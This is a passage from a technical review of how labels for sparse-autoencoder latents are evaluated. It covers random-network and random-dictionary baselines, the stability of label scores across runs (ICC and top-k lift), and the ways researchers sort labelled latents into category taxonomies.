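A random network can produce latents that can be labelled because it processes the same word similarly each time. In the untrained version, one latent fired on "papers" and another on "trainers". The "papers" latent got a reasonable label about written documents, but other labels overstated what the latent detected. A latent in a randomised model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the explainer labelled it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

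An annotator could use these labels in a taxonomy without changing them. Another latent from a randomised model fired on "Christian", mostly in the name Hans Christian Andersen, and its label mentions religion. An annotator might well file it under "religion", although the model can't write a sentence.

Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores had missed. They measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

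$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation, across its strongest examples, that falls on token $v$. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the untrained and randomised versions, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor labels in those versions, but in the trained models some of them had high-scoring labels. The trained models had therefore learned patterns that no single word accounts for, and some labels described those patterns well.

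This fits the main reply to the paper. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that the scores were similar because single-token latents are the easiest to label. The commenter also noted that Bricken and colleagues had tried random weights on their one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token latents, such as "span" and "file", and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of LaTeX or computer code, for which they could not find sensible interpretations. Heap and colleagues do not dispute that trained models contain more than these kinds of latents, but they claim that an average label score doesn't show it.

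The more of an ordinary dictionary's latents respond to single tokens, the more the problem affects it. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* reports that, among 3.5 million latents from five models, such latents were concentrated in layer 0, with far fewer at larger scale. High scores in later layers are therefore unlikely to come only from single-token latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer another way to tell a trained model from a random one. They trained dictionaries repeatedly from different random starting points and checked which latents reappeared. A latent counted as stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more. A large share of latents were stable for trained GPT-2, but that share fell sharply for a GPT-2 with random weights, even though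 labels for its latents could still get high detection scores.

In the trained model, the labels of stable latents were also worded differently from those of latents that almost never reappeared. The word "substring" occurred in 11% of labels for stable latents and 39% of labels for the others, while "phrase" occurred in 32% and 4%, respectively. GPT-5 classified latents into the two groups from their labels alone with 88% accuracy. This is a reason to be somewhat more suspicious of labels about word fragments, although a latent can recur in every dictionary and still have the wrong label.

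*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found similar evidence without autoencoders by searching the raw dimensions of three models for 175 features. With random weights, none of the features met the paper's threshold in Qwen 3.5 4B or Gemma 3 4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. Interpretability evaluations can therefore be designed to detect random networks.

### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. Besides ordinary dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each, they trained three restricted kinds:

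- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent keeps the random direction it started with.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder.** The random weights that determine how strongly each latent responds to an activation vector stay fixed. Training adjusts only the threshold for firing and the decoder.

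GPT-4o mini labelled 200 latents from each dictionary and judged 50 activating and 50 random passages per label. Labels for the ordinary dictionary scored 0.90 on average, and those for the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents still had labels that scored above 0.7. One label from the soft-frozen or frozen-encoder dictionary described words expressing kindness and positive traits, and it would fit in a published list of examples.

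The near tie between 0.88 and 0.90 is less damning than it looks. In the soft-frozen dictionary only the directions are restricted, while the encoder, which controls where a latent fires, learns freely. Labels of this kind describe where a latent fires. The limit on directions is also fairly loose. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, a latent's direction can be written as

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any perpendicular direction, both of length 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature. Training can therefore point $u$ almost exactly at that feature, which gives $w$ a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the permitted directions have practically no chance of coming within 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. That is correct, but it leaves plenty of room for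 partial alignment.

The frozen encoder is a better test of labels, because training can't change which direction in the model's activity each latent responds to. Here the labels were worse than for an ordinary dictionary. Even so, as many as 30% of them scored above 0.7. The old experiment on BERT suggests this is because the texts furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. The result casts doubt on using a few attractive labels as evidence that a dictionary is good, but it does not show that random dictionaries are as easy to label as trained ones.

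Korznikov and colleagues also compared the dictionaries on other tasks. No restricted version kept up on all of them:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one latent | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

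Their experiment with artificial data gives a more direct reason for caution, because the true features were known. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others, and trained four autoencoder designs to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. Real features are unlikely to be as independent as these, so the percentages don't apply to language models. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

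### Missing behaviour and missing effects

A label may describe a real pattern and score well, yet leave out much of what a unit does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues raised this problem in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in an OpenAI model. They tested whether a neuron fired on all the texts its description covered and on no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even descriptions with high simulation scores could fail both tests.

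A label can score well even if it describes only part of a latent's behaviour. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, but on only 0.01% of tokens overall. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so a yes-or-no test on that sample can't check the label. Most pipelines avoid this by adding passages known to activate the latent. But if they add only the passages that activate it most strongly, and those all mention Socrates, the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score even though it omits Los Angeles.

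Zhang and Wang also object to averaging scores over latents as if all mattered equally. They define a latent's dominance as its share of the total activation on a token:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

In the dictionaries studied, which held 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently firing latents accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation. The most dominant latents were also harder to interpret and more often duplicated one another. A high average score can therefore hide poor labels on the most active latents. A taxonomy that counts the latents in each category has the same weakness, because it gives a latent that fires constantly the same weight as one that hardly ever fires.

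Labels based on activating texts often predict a latent's effects on the model poorly, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, but a successful intervention can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount an example from Makelov and colleagues (2024), who edited a model along a direction made of two parts, one that tracked the concept but had no influence on the output and one that could influence the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, changing the model's answer by a route the model doesn't ordinarily use. Conversely, switching off a latent that the model does use may change nothing, because another pathway does the same job.

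## Would a repeat of the process give the same scores?

A label's score depends partly on choices unrelated to the latent, such as which passages a random sample contains. Two studies from 2026 repeated the process with different choices. Van der Ben and colleagues found that individual latents' scores changed so much between random samples that rankings of latents were close to arbitrary. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the average score in SAEBench's labelling task varied by only about 0.004 between runs. These findings can both be true because random errors in the scores of single latents mostly cancel out in an average.

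### Measuring agreement between runs

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the latents' long-run average scores, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of a single latent's score from run to run. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor, values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and values above 0.75 good.

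With $k$ runs, the simplest estimate is $(B - W)/(B + (k-1)W)$, where $B$ is $k$ times the variance of the latents' averages and $W$ is the average variance of one latent's scores. The table applies it to three invented latents, comparing one first run with three possible second runs:

| Run | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Average | ICC with first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | |
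| Second run, small changes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Second run, order reversed | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.71 |
| Second run, everything 0.4 lower | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

Reversing the order leaves the average at 0.7, so a stable average is no evidence that single scores are stable. (Researchers usually treat a negative ICC estimate as zero.) In the last row the ranking is the same as before, but the ICC is zero because this version of the formula counts a shift in all of a run's scores as noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, call this version misleading when such shifts occur and recommend also calculating one that ignores them.

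Top-k overlap measures whether two runs pick the same best latents. Suppose each run scores 250 latents and lists its top ten. The Jaccard index divides the number of latents on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would share 0.4 latents on average, and van der Ben and colleagues take the index expected by chance as $k/(2N-k)$, which is 10/490 or about 0.02. They divide the observed index by this to get the lift, so a lift of 1 is no better than chance. One shared latent gives an index of 1/19 and a lift of 2.6, nine give a lift of 40, and identical lists give 49.

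### Four changes to one pipeline

Van der Ben and colleagues studied one main dictionary for Pythia-160M and one for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment and scored labels by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, always with Gemini Flash as the scorer. They changed one part of the process at a time:

- **Corpus.** They labelled and scored the same latents on the Pile, filtered web text, Wikipedia and computer code.
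- **Draw.** Five times, they took ten random passages from a latent's 100 strongest, wrote a new label and scored it.
- **Explainer.** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the label.
- **Paraphrase.** Gemini Flash reworded each label three times without changing its meaning.

The table gives the ICC for each change, with Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
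|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

Detection scores stay consistent when a different model writes the label or the wording changes, but not when the passages change. Low agreement across corpora isn't necessarily an error, since a latent may really behave differently in code and in Wikipedia. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and filtered web text, which are similar, and differences between corpora can't explain disagreement between samples from a single corpus.

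Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test passages. For one Pythia latent, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, and three were identical. The simulation scores still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 and purity from 0.30 to 0.79, while detection stayed at 0.65, so the labels were not the main cause of the variation. This makes the high figures for explainers less reassuring, because both explainers' labels were apparently tested on the same passages. A favourable set of passages would raise both scores, and the effect would look like a lasting property of the latent.

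The lift for the ten highest-scoring latents follows a similar pattern:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.68 / 0.97 | 4.34 / 9.22 | 2.81 / 1.65 | 3.85 / 4.57 |
| Draw | 0.82 / 0.97 | 2.09 / 0.99 | 6.19 / 4.52 | 1.68 / 2.22 |
| Explainer | 12.15 / 6.07 | 2.56 / 6.07 | 8.58 / 8.60 | 20.83 / 3.82 |
| Paraphrase | 28.22 / 43.76 | 42.87 / 43.76 | 9.25 / 12.07 | 42.87 / 30.20 |

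Top-ten lists based on detection scores from two different draws shared less than one latent on average. Even the two explainers' lists shared only one latent on Pythia and three on Apertus, despite the high ICCs. Ties may explain the low overlap. Detection used ten activating and ten random passages, so scores move in steps of 0.05, and many latents must have tied for the last places in the top ten.

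For their headline result, Van der Ben and colleagues compared three autoencoder designs and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each source. The four pipeline choices together contributed more than design for every scoring method on both models. Draws contributed about half of the variance in simulation scores and over 60% in purity scores, while the corpus contributed 60% in detection scores on Pythia and 46% on Apertus. Design contributed 3% or less, except for detection on Apertus, where it contributed 15% and one design averaged 0.70 against 0.62 for the other two. Some of these shares differ between the paper's text and its detailed table, but the conclusion is the same in both.

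The result matters most for comparing scores from different papers. Researchers who score two designs themselves can use the same corpus and explainer for both, which removes much of the variation that van der Ben and colleagues measured.

### How noisy were the tests themselves?

Some of the instability probably comes from this particular set-up. Across draws, the standard deviation of detection scores between latents was only 0.05 to 0.06, about as much as one changed judgement moves a score. The test is too coarse to rank latents that differ so little. The ICC also depends on how much the sampled latents differ. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* notes that choosing participants with larger differences in age would raise the ICC. Similarly, a sample containing both very clear and very obscure latents would have given higher ICCs with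 the same measurement error.

The fuzzing results are even harder to generalise. Van der Ben and colleagues' average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, far below the median of 0.76 that Paulo and colleagues reported. Scores that low are little better than guessing which markings are right, so there was little for a repeat to reproduce. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their simulation scores as token-level, but in the printed prompt they ask for one number per passage. If the test used 20 passages, as detection did, a correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.2.

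The simulation averages also moved in a suspicious way:

| Model | Draw 0 | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Two models with entirely different latents had their best and worst results on the same draws, and purity shows a similar match. Independent random samples wouldn't produce this pattern. Something specific to each draw, perhaps its random seed, probably affected every latent.

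Liljequist and colleagues warn about this kind of shift, and van der Ben and colleagues used the version of the ICC that counts it as noise. A rough correction for it, based on the published averages and standard deviations, raises the ICCs for simulation and purity across draws from below zero to between 0.01 and 0.12, which is still poor. The top-ten lists, which a uniform shift can't change, also barely overlapped.

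The corpora were also small. The strongest passages in 320,000 tokens are less extreme than those in 10 million, and a second sample is more likely to contain different ones. Van der Ben and colleagues list further limits, including the use of a single scorer and one layer per model, and they don't claim that their results hold for all set-ups.

### Why the average is stable

Chanin ran SAEBench's labelling task five times on a Gemma 2 2B dictionary of 65,000 latents. Each run used a new random seed and covered 1,000 latents. The mean score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. For three other dictionaries, from Gemma 2, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, the standard deviation was 0.003 or 0.004.

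The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Because Chanin estimated the deviation $s$ from only five runs, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.78:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93 \times 0.004 \approx 0.016$$

A gap smaller than 0.016 between two dictionaries' scores could therefore easily be due to chance. Scoring each dictionary five times and comparing the averages would lower this threshold to about 0.006.

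These small deviations are compatible with large errors for single latents. If errors are independent, averaging over $n$ latents divides the standard deviation of the score by $\sqrt{n}$. A standard deviation of 0.15 per latent would become $0.15/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.005, for an average over 1000 latents, which is close to what Chanin measured.

The error for a single latent can also be estimated from the spread of the averages. In one variant, Chanin kept the same 1,000 latents in every run, so that only the rest of the process could vary. The averages had a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.003, which implies an error of roughly 0.06 to 0.09 for a single latent. Karvonen and colleagues test each label on 14 passages, so an error of that size is equivalent to about one passage being judged differently. The detection scores of van der Ben and colleagues are consistent with this. Their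 averages stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 on Pythia and between 0.599 and 0.604 on Apertus, although the rankings changed almost completely.

An average over fewer latents is less stable. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the same task but reports the average over a random 100 of the 1,000 latents. Based on Chanin's figures, that average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, and two such scores would have to differ by 0.05 to count as different.

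Averaging also fails when the errors are shared. If every score in a run moves by the same random amount, with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{shared}}$, then

$$\text{variance of the average} = \sigma^2_{\text{shared}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{own}}}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{own}}$ is the variance of the errors that are separate for each latent. Adding latents shrinks only the second term. The simulation averages on Pythia would have varied by about 0.02 if the errors of its 239 latents had been independent, but they ranged from −0.12 to 0.52.

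Even a repeatable average may not show which of two dictionaries is better. Chanin trained four deliberately different dictionaries and scored them at many points during training. The differences between their labelling scores were only 1.8 times the noise from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 14.2 times for reconstruction error. Chanin describes picking the better dictionary from a single checkpoint at such a low ratio as roughly a coin flip.

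In a comparison of four similar dictionaries, each trained from three random starting points, the choice of dictionary accounted for 16% of the variance in labelling scores. Changes between checkpoints, some of them real improvement, accounted for 72%. The same dictionary scored highest for two of the starting points, but a different one did for the third.

A dictionary's labelling score can stay the same even when its decoder directions are wrong. Chanin shuffled a dictionary's decoder directions, so that each latent fired as before but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The shuffled dictionary scored 0.790, the same as the intact one, while a random dictionary scored 0.694.

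### Single assignments and totals

A taxonomy contains claims about single latents, such as "latent 4,012 belongs under reasoning", and claims about totals, such as "8% of latents belong under reasoning". Neither study sorted latents into categories, but the same arithmetic applies to categories if categorisation errors behave similarly.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 latents are borderline cases, equally likely to be assigned to "reasoning" or "mathematics" on each run. On average, 25 of them will change category between two runs, but a chart of category sizes will look almost the same, because the number assigned to "reasoning" has a standard deviation of only 3.5, or 0.35% of the dictionary.

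That protection is weaker for small categories, because a category of ten latents has few errors to cancel out. The protection disappears if the latents share the same error. A new explainer that tends to use the word "mathematics" could move all 50 borderline latents at once, however large the dictionary.

Filtering by score makes individual assignments even less stable. If a latent's scores average 0.84 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.08, it will fall below a cut-off of 0.8 in about three runs out of ten. Using the highest-scoring latents as examples of a category is also risky, because their high scores may be partly due to a lucky draw of passages.

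In an example from Apertus, the explainer gave the same latent a different label on each of three datasets: headings and titles on the Pile, attribution of statements on Wikipedia, and assembly language on code. The simulation scores were all between 0.68 and 0.82. An annotator could reasonably file this latent under document structure, reported speech or programming, and the scores would give no reason to reject any of these choices. Van der Ben and colleagues chose the example by hand, so it doesn't show how common such latents are.

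More testing per latent would help. If one run has an ICC of $\rho$, the average of $m$ comparable runs has an ICC of

$$\rho_m = \frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The detection figure on Pythia is 0.178, and raising it to 0.5 would take five draws, or 14 to reach 0.75. On Apertus, where the figure is 0.071, it would take 14 draws to reach 0.5 and 40 to reach 0.75. Each draw used only 20 test passages, so the 200 that Paulo and colleagues use for each label should already give much steadier scores.

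### Checking and reporting stability

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that researchers can run before interpreting label scores:

1. Choose one part of the process to vary, by default the random draw, since it costs little to repeat and is often the least stable.
2. Run the whole evaluation several times, changing only that part.
3. Calculate the ICC across latents. A value below 0.5 means that the scores are unreliable.
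4. Calculate the lift for the top-k lists. A value below 2 means that the choice of top latents is close to chance.

Passing both tests is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the scores measure the right thing. Similar wording between labels cannot replace the check, as the latent for algebraic equations shows. Given the shifts between draws, it would be sensible to add the version of the ICC that ignores them. A large gap between the two versions would point to a problem with whole runs rather than single latents.

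They also propose that papers report five things:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and domain |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation |
| Explainer | Model name and version |
| Stability | ICC, top-k lift or both |

The list omits the scorer and the mix of test passages. Gerasimov and colleagues say they follow SAEBench's defaults, but they describe a test with 12 activating passages and 2 random ones, while SAEBench uses 4 and 10. The difference matters because, if the random passages don't activate the latent, a scorer that always answers yes would get 0.86 on their mix and 0.29 on SAEBench's. The description may just contain a mistake, but a reader would need to know whether it does before comparing the two sets of scores.

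Repeating a run is cheap enough to do routinely. Chanin's repeat experiment on four dictionaries cost about $30 in OpenAI fees for labelling.

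## How are latents sorted into categories?

To turn labelled latents into a taxonomy, researchers must decide what the annotator reads, where the categories come from, whether a latent can belong to several, and what to do with latents that fit none. Each decision can change the sizes of the categories even if every label stays the same.

### The label or the texts behind it

An annotator can read either the label or the passages that activate the latent. Reading the label takes much less compute, since forty passages of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens per latent, roughly forty times the length of a typical label.

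The drawback is that a mistake in the label carries over to the category. If the invented "therefore" latent is labelled "mathematical reasoning", even a skilled annotator who sees only the label has no reason to file it under connecting words, where it belongs.

An annotator who reads the passages can still choose the wrong category. If a latent responds to connecting words but its strongest examples are all proofs, an annotator who sees only those examples and sorts them by subject will choose mathematics. A random sample of the latent's examples would correct that, but the annotator also has to see which word is marked to choose the category "connecting words".

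A check that compares categories only with labels can miss errors caused by wrong labels. Suppose 80% of labels are right, and the annotator puts 95% of labels in the category that fits their wording. If a wrong label still leads to the right category 30% of the time, the share of latents in the right category is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.82, but the check would give 95%.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, sorted 14,565 latents of Gemma 2 2B by their Neuronpedia labels. They asked GPT-4.1-nano whether each label was related to "computer code, programming languages, or math", and separately whether it was related to "syntax or text structure". If either answer was yes, they put the latent in a category for formal reasoning, so a latent that fires on commas could be included. In the main text, they describe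 the sorting as based on whether a latent activates on such inputs, but GPT-4.1-nano was given only the labels.

They found that these latents were more common at both ends of a scale from mainly affecting the next token to mainly affecting later ones. They tested this partly without labels, by forcing latents on while the model wrote. The model produced more code and punctuation than average when the latents forced on were ones that mainly affect later tokens, but not when they were ones that mainly affect the next token.

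### A fixed list of seven categories

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used a fixed list to describe what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Chopra trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks: solving school mathematics problems, judging whether one sentence follows from another, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The model's activation vectors kept nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.96, but the activations of the latents changed much more. To find out which latents were involved, Chopra took these steps:

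1. Compare the activation vectors before and after fine-tuning, and find the main directions in which they moved.
2. Push the original vectors along each direction and record which latents switch on or off.
3. Keep the directions that switch unusually many latents, and for each one take the ten latents that switch most often.
4. Look up the latents' labels on Neuronpedia.
5. Have GPT-5.4-mini assign each label to exactly one category.

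Chopra also categorised the latents whose decoder directions were closest to each direction of movement. The categories came from reading labels by hand, and the prompt defines them mostly by example:

| Category | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Persona | Greetings, apologies, offers of help |
| Structure | Bullet points, markdown, JSON formatting |
| Code | Code snippets, API terms, HTML tags |
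| Reasoning | "because", "therefore", mathematical deductions |
| Safety | Violence, refusals, legal disclaimers |
| Multilingual | Foreign-language words, Cyrillic and Asian scripts |
| Collateral | Random trivia, unrelated people and places |

In the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini is also told that the latents come from a study of fine-tuning and is asked which goal of fine-tuning best explains each one. Latents unrelated to an assistant's abilities go under Collateral. The model returns the category with a confidence score and a short justification.

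Chopra's definition of Reasoning includes "therefore" as an example, so the invented latent would go in that category even if its label correctly read "the word 'therefore'". Better labels can't prevent this because the problem is in the category's definition. Chopra can define reasoning this way, but someone who sees only a chart of category sizes will probably take "Reasoning" to mean more than connecting words. The definitions also overlap, so a latent for the French word "donc", which means "therefore", fits both Reasoning and Multilingual.

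The table shows the results for latents that switched on or off, using dictionaries of 262,144 latents. It converts Chopra's percentages back into numbers of latents:

| Task and layer | Code | Structure | Reasoning | Persona | Safety | Multilingual | Collateral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, layer 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Mathematics, layer 22 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 20 |
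| Sentence logic, layer 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Sentence logic, layer 22 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Refusals, layer 7 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| Refusals, layer 22 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Tool calls, layer 7 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Tool calls, layer 22 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 50 |

Chopra points out that code is the largest category at layer 22 for both mathematics and sentence logic, although neither task involves programming. But for mathematics it leads by only one latent, and Chopra doesn't report how the whole dictionary divides among the categories. If a quarter of all latents at layer 22 were about code, five out of 20 would be expected by chance.

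The totals are even less informative, because each is ten times the number of directions kept in step 3. Refusal training is the only task with more switched latents at layer 7 than at layer 22, and Chopra takes this as a sign that safety training acts on earlier layers. But the 30 latents at layer 7 come from three directions, and the ten at layer 22 come from one.

Chopra treats a large share of Collateral latents as evidence that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated material. But GPT-5.4-mini would probably also choose Collateral when a label is vague or wrong, so bad labels would look like side effects of training. A separate option for labels too unclear to classify would help to distinguish bad labels from real side effects.

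Chopra reports no human check of GPT-5.4-mini's category assignments and no measure of agreement between annotators. In an appendix, Chopra repeats the analysis with smaller dictionaries, which tests whether the results depend on dictionary size but not whether the assignments are correct.

### Grading each behaviour separately

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, also used a fixed list but did not make the annotator choose between categories. They compared three versions of Qwen3-4B: the base model, one fine-tuned on worked solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. EleutherAI's software wrote several candidate labels for each latent and kept the one with the best detection score, provided it passed a quality threshold. A language model then graded the labels against five behaviours, one at a time:

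- **Calculation:** carrying out arithmetic or algebra.
- **Enumeration:** listing every case that meets some conditions.
- **Simulation:** tracing a process step by step.
- **Fact retrieval:** recalling a definition, theorem or other known fact.
- **Diagnostic:** finding and explaining an error.

The prompt includes a description, keywords and typical signs for each behaviour. The grader gives each label a score from 0 to 1 for each behaviour, and the latent counts towards the behaviour if the score is at least 0.5. A latent can therefore count towards several behaviours or none, so the five shares needn't add up to 100%. Under Chopra's rule, by contrast, one category's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

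The cut-off makes the shares sensitive to how generously the grader scores. If 60 of 1,000 labels score at least 0.5 for calculation and another 80 score between 0.4 and 0.5, a grader that gave every label 0.1 more would raise the category's share from 6% to 14% without any change in the latents. Reporting the distribution of scores would show how many labels are close to the cut-off.

The definitions also include surface cues, as Chopra's do. They list phrases such as "wait" and "let's recheck" among the typical signs of diagnostic behaviour, so a latent that responds only to the word "wait" could be classified as detecting errors.

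Bai and colleagues found that, at layer 16, fact retrieval and diagnostic behaviour had larger shares in both trained versions than in the base model. The shares for calculation and simulation changed little, and enumeration was rare in all three versions. But they trained separate dictionaries for the three versions, so some of the difference may come from the dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that some latents almost never reappear when a dictionary is retrained on the same model.

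To check the categories, they plan to go back to the texts and test whether the latents' activations predict which behaviour a text involves. Where the predictions disagree with the grader, they plan to inspect the activating passages by hand. They give no results from this check.

### Categories grown from the data

A fixed list can't reveal a category that its author didn't think of. The alternative is to group similar latents or labels first and name the groups afterwards.

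Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, do this to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. Their autoencoder has 3,000 latents and doesn't read either model's internal activity. Its input is a vector representing a word in context, together with the probability that each model gives the word. Each latent therefore picks out a group of words, and the researchers keep those on which the two models clearly differ. They then label and sort the latents as follows:

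1. Show Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 20 of the words that activate the latent most strongly, each in context. Claude decides whether they form a coherent group and, if so, writes a label.
2. Show Claude the label and the examples again. It can keep the label, replace it, split it in two or reject the group.
3. Check the result by hand. The researchers rewrite slightly inaccurate labels and discard latents if the label fits fewer than ten of the examples or the group isn't coherent.
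4. Sort the remaining labels into broader groups, using a clustering algorithm, a language model that reads the whole list, and their own judgement.

The second step is a useful safeguard because Claude checks the label against the texts before anyone assigns it to a group. It misses some problems, as the researchers still had to rewrite some labels and discard some latents by hand. They don't report how many, so their study gives no error rate for labels that have been through both rounds.

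Tjuatja and Neubig's published lists also show how counting latents can exaggerate a category. In a comparison of two sizes of the open model OLMo 2, five latents favoured the smaller one. Four of the five have descriptions about references to original illustrations in HTML files, and their statistics are identical. A category for web documents would therefore contain four latents for what is apparently one recurring phrase. Tjuatja and Neubig explain that such latents respond to many of the same words, so merging latents with overlapping examples before counting would remove most of this overcounting.

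Researchers who cluster latents still have to decide what the categories are about. A latent for opening quotation marks in dialogue could go with other punctuation marks or with other features of fiction. Tjuatja and Neubig mostly grouped by context, but say that someone interested in the form of words could group the same labels differently.

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, took their candidate categories from texts instead of latents. A language model read 3,600 stories and other samples from their book-writing model and proposed short labels for recurring patterns. The researchers used a text-embedding model to group labels with similar meanings and a language model to merge the duplicates in each group, which left 1,632 labels. They then searched for latents that fired where the language model found each pattern, and renamed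 the latents after reading the passages that activated them. Renaming matters because a latent that fires in detective stories may respond to something narrower than the genre. After further tests, they kept six writing mechanisms in three families, one of which covers danger and conflict.

It is also possible to group latents without using labels at all. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent each latent by the activation vectors of the tokens on which it fires most strongly. Each token gets a weight in proportion to the latent's activation there, and the weights add up to 1. The distance between latents $i$ and $j$ is the lowest cost of rearranging one latent's weights to match the other's:

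$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, c_{pq}$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the weight moved from token $p$ to token $q$, and $c_{pq}$ is the distance between their vectors. Suppose two latents fire on the same two tokens, which are 10 units apart. If one latent has weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the other has 0.5 and 0.5, matching them means moving a weight of 0.3 over a distance of 10, so the latents are 0.3 × 10 = 3 units apart. A standard clustering algorithm then groups latents that are close together.

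A wrong label can't affect this grouping. But the method uses only the contexts where a latent activates most strongly, so it would represent the "therefore" latent entirely by proofs. The groups also have no names, and naming them brings back the problems of labelling.

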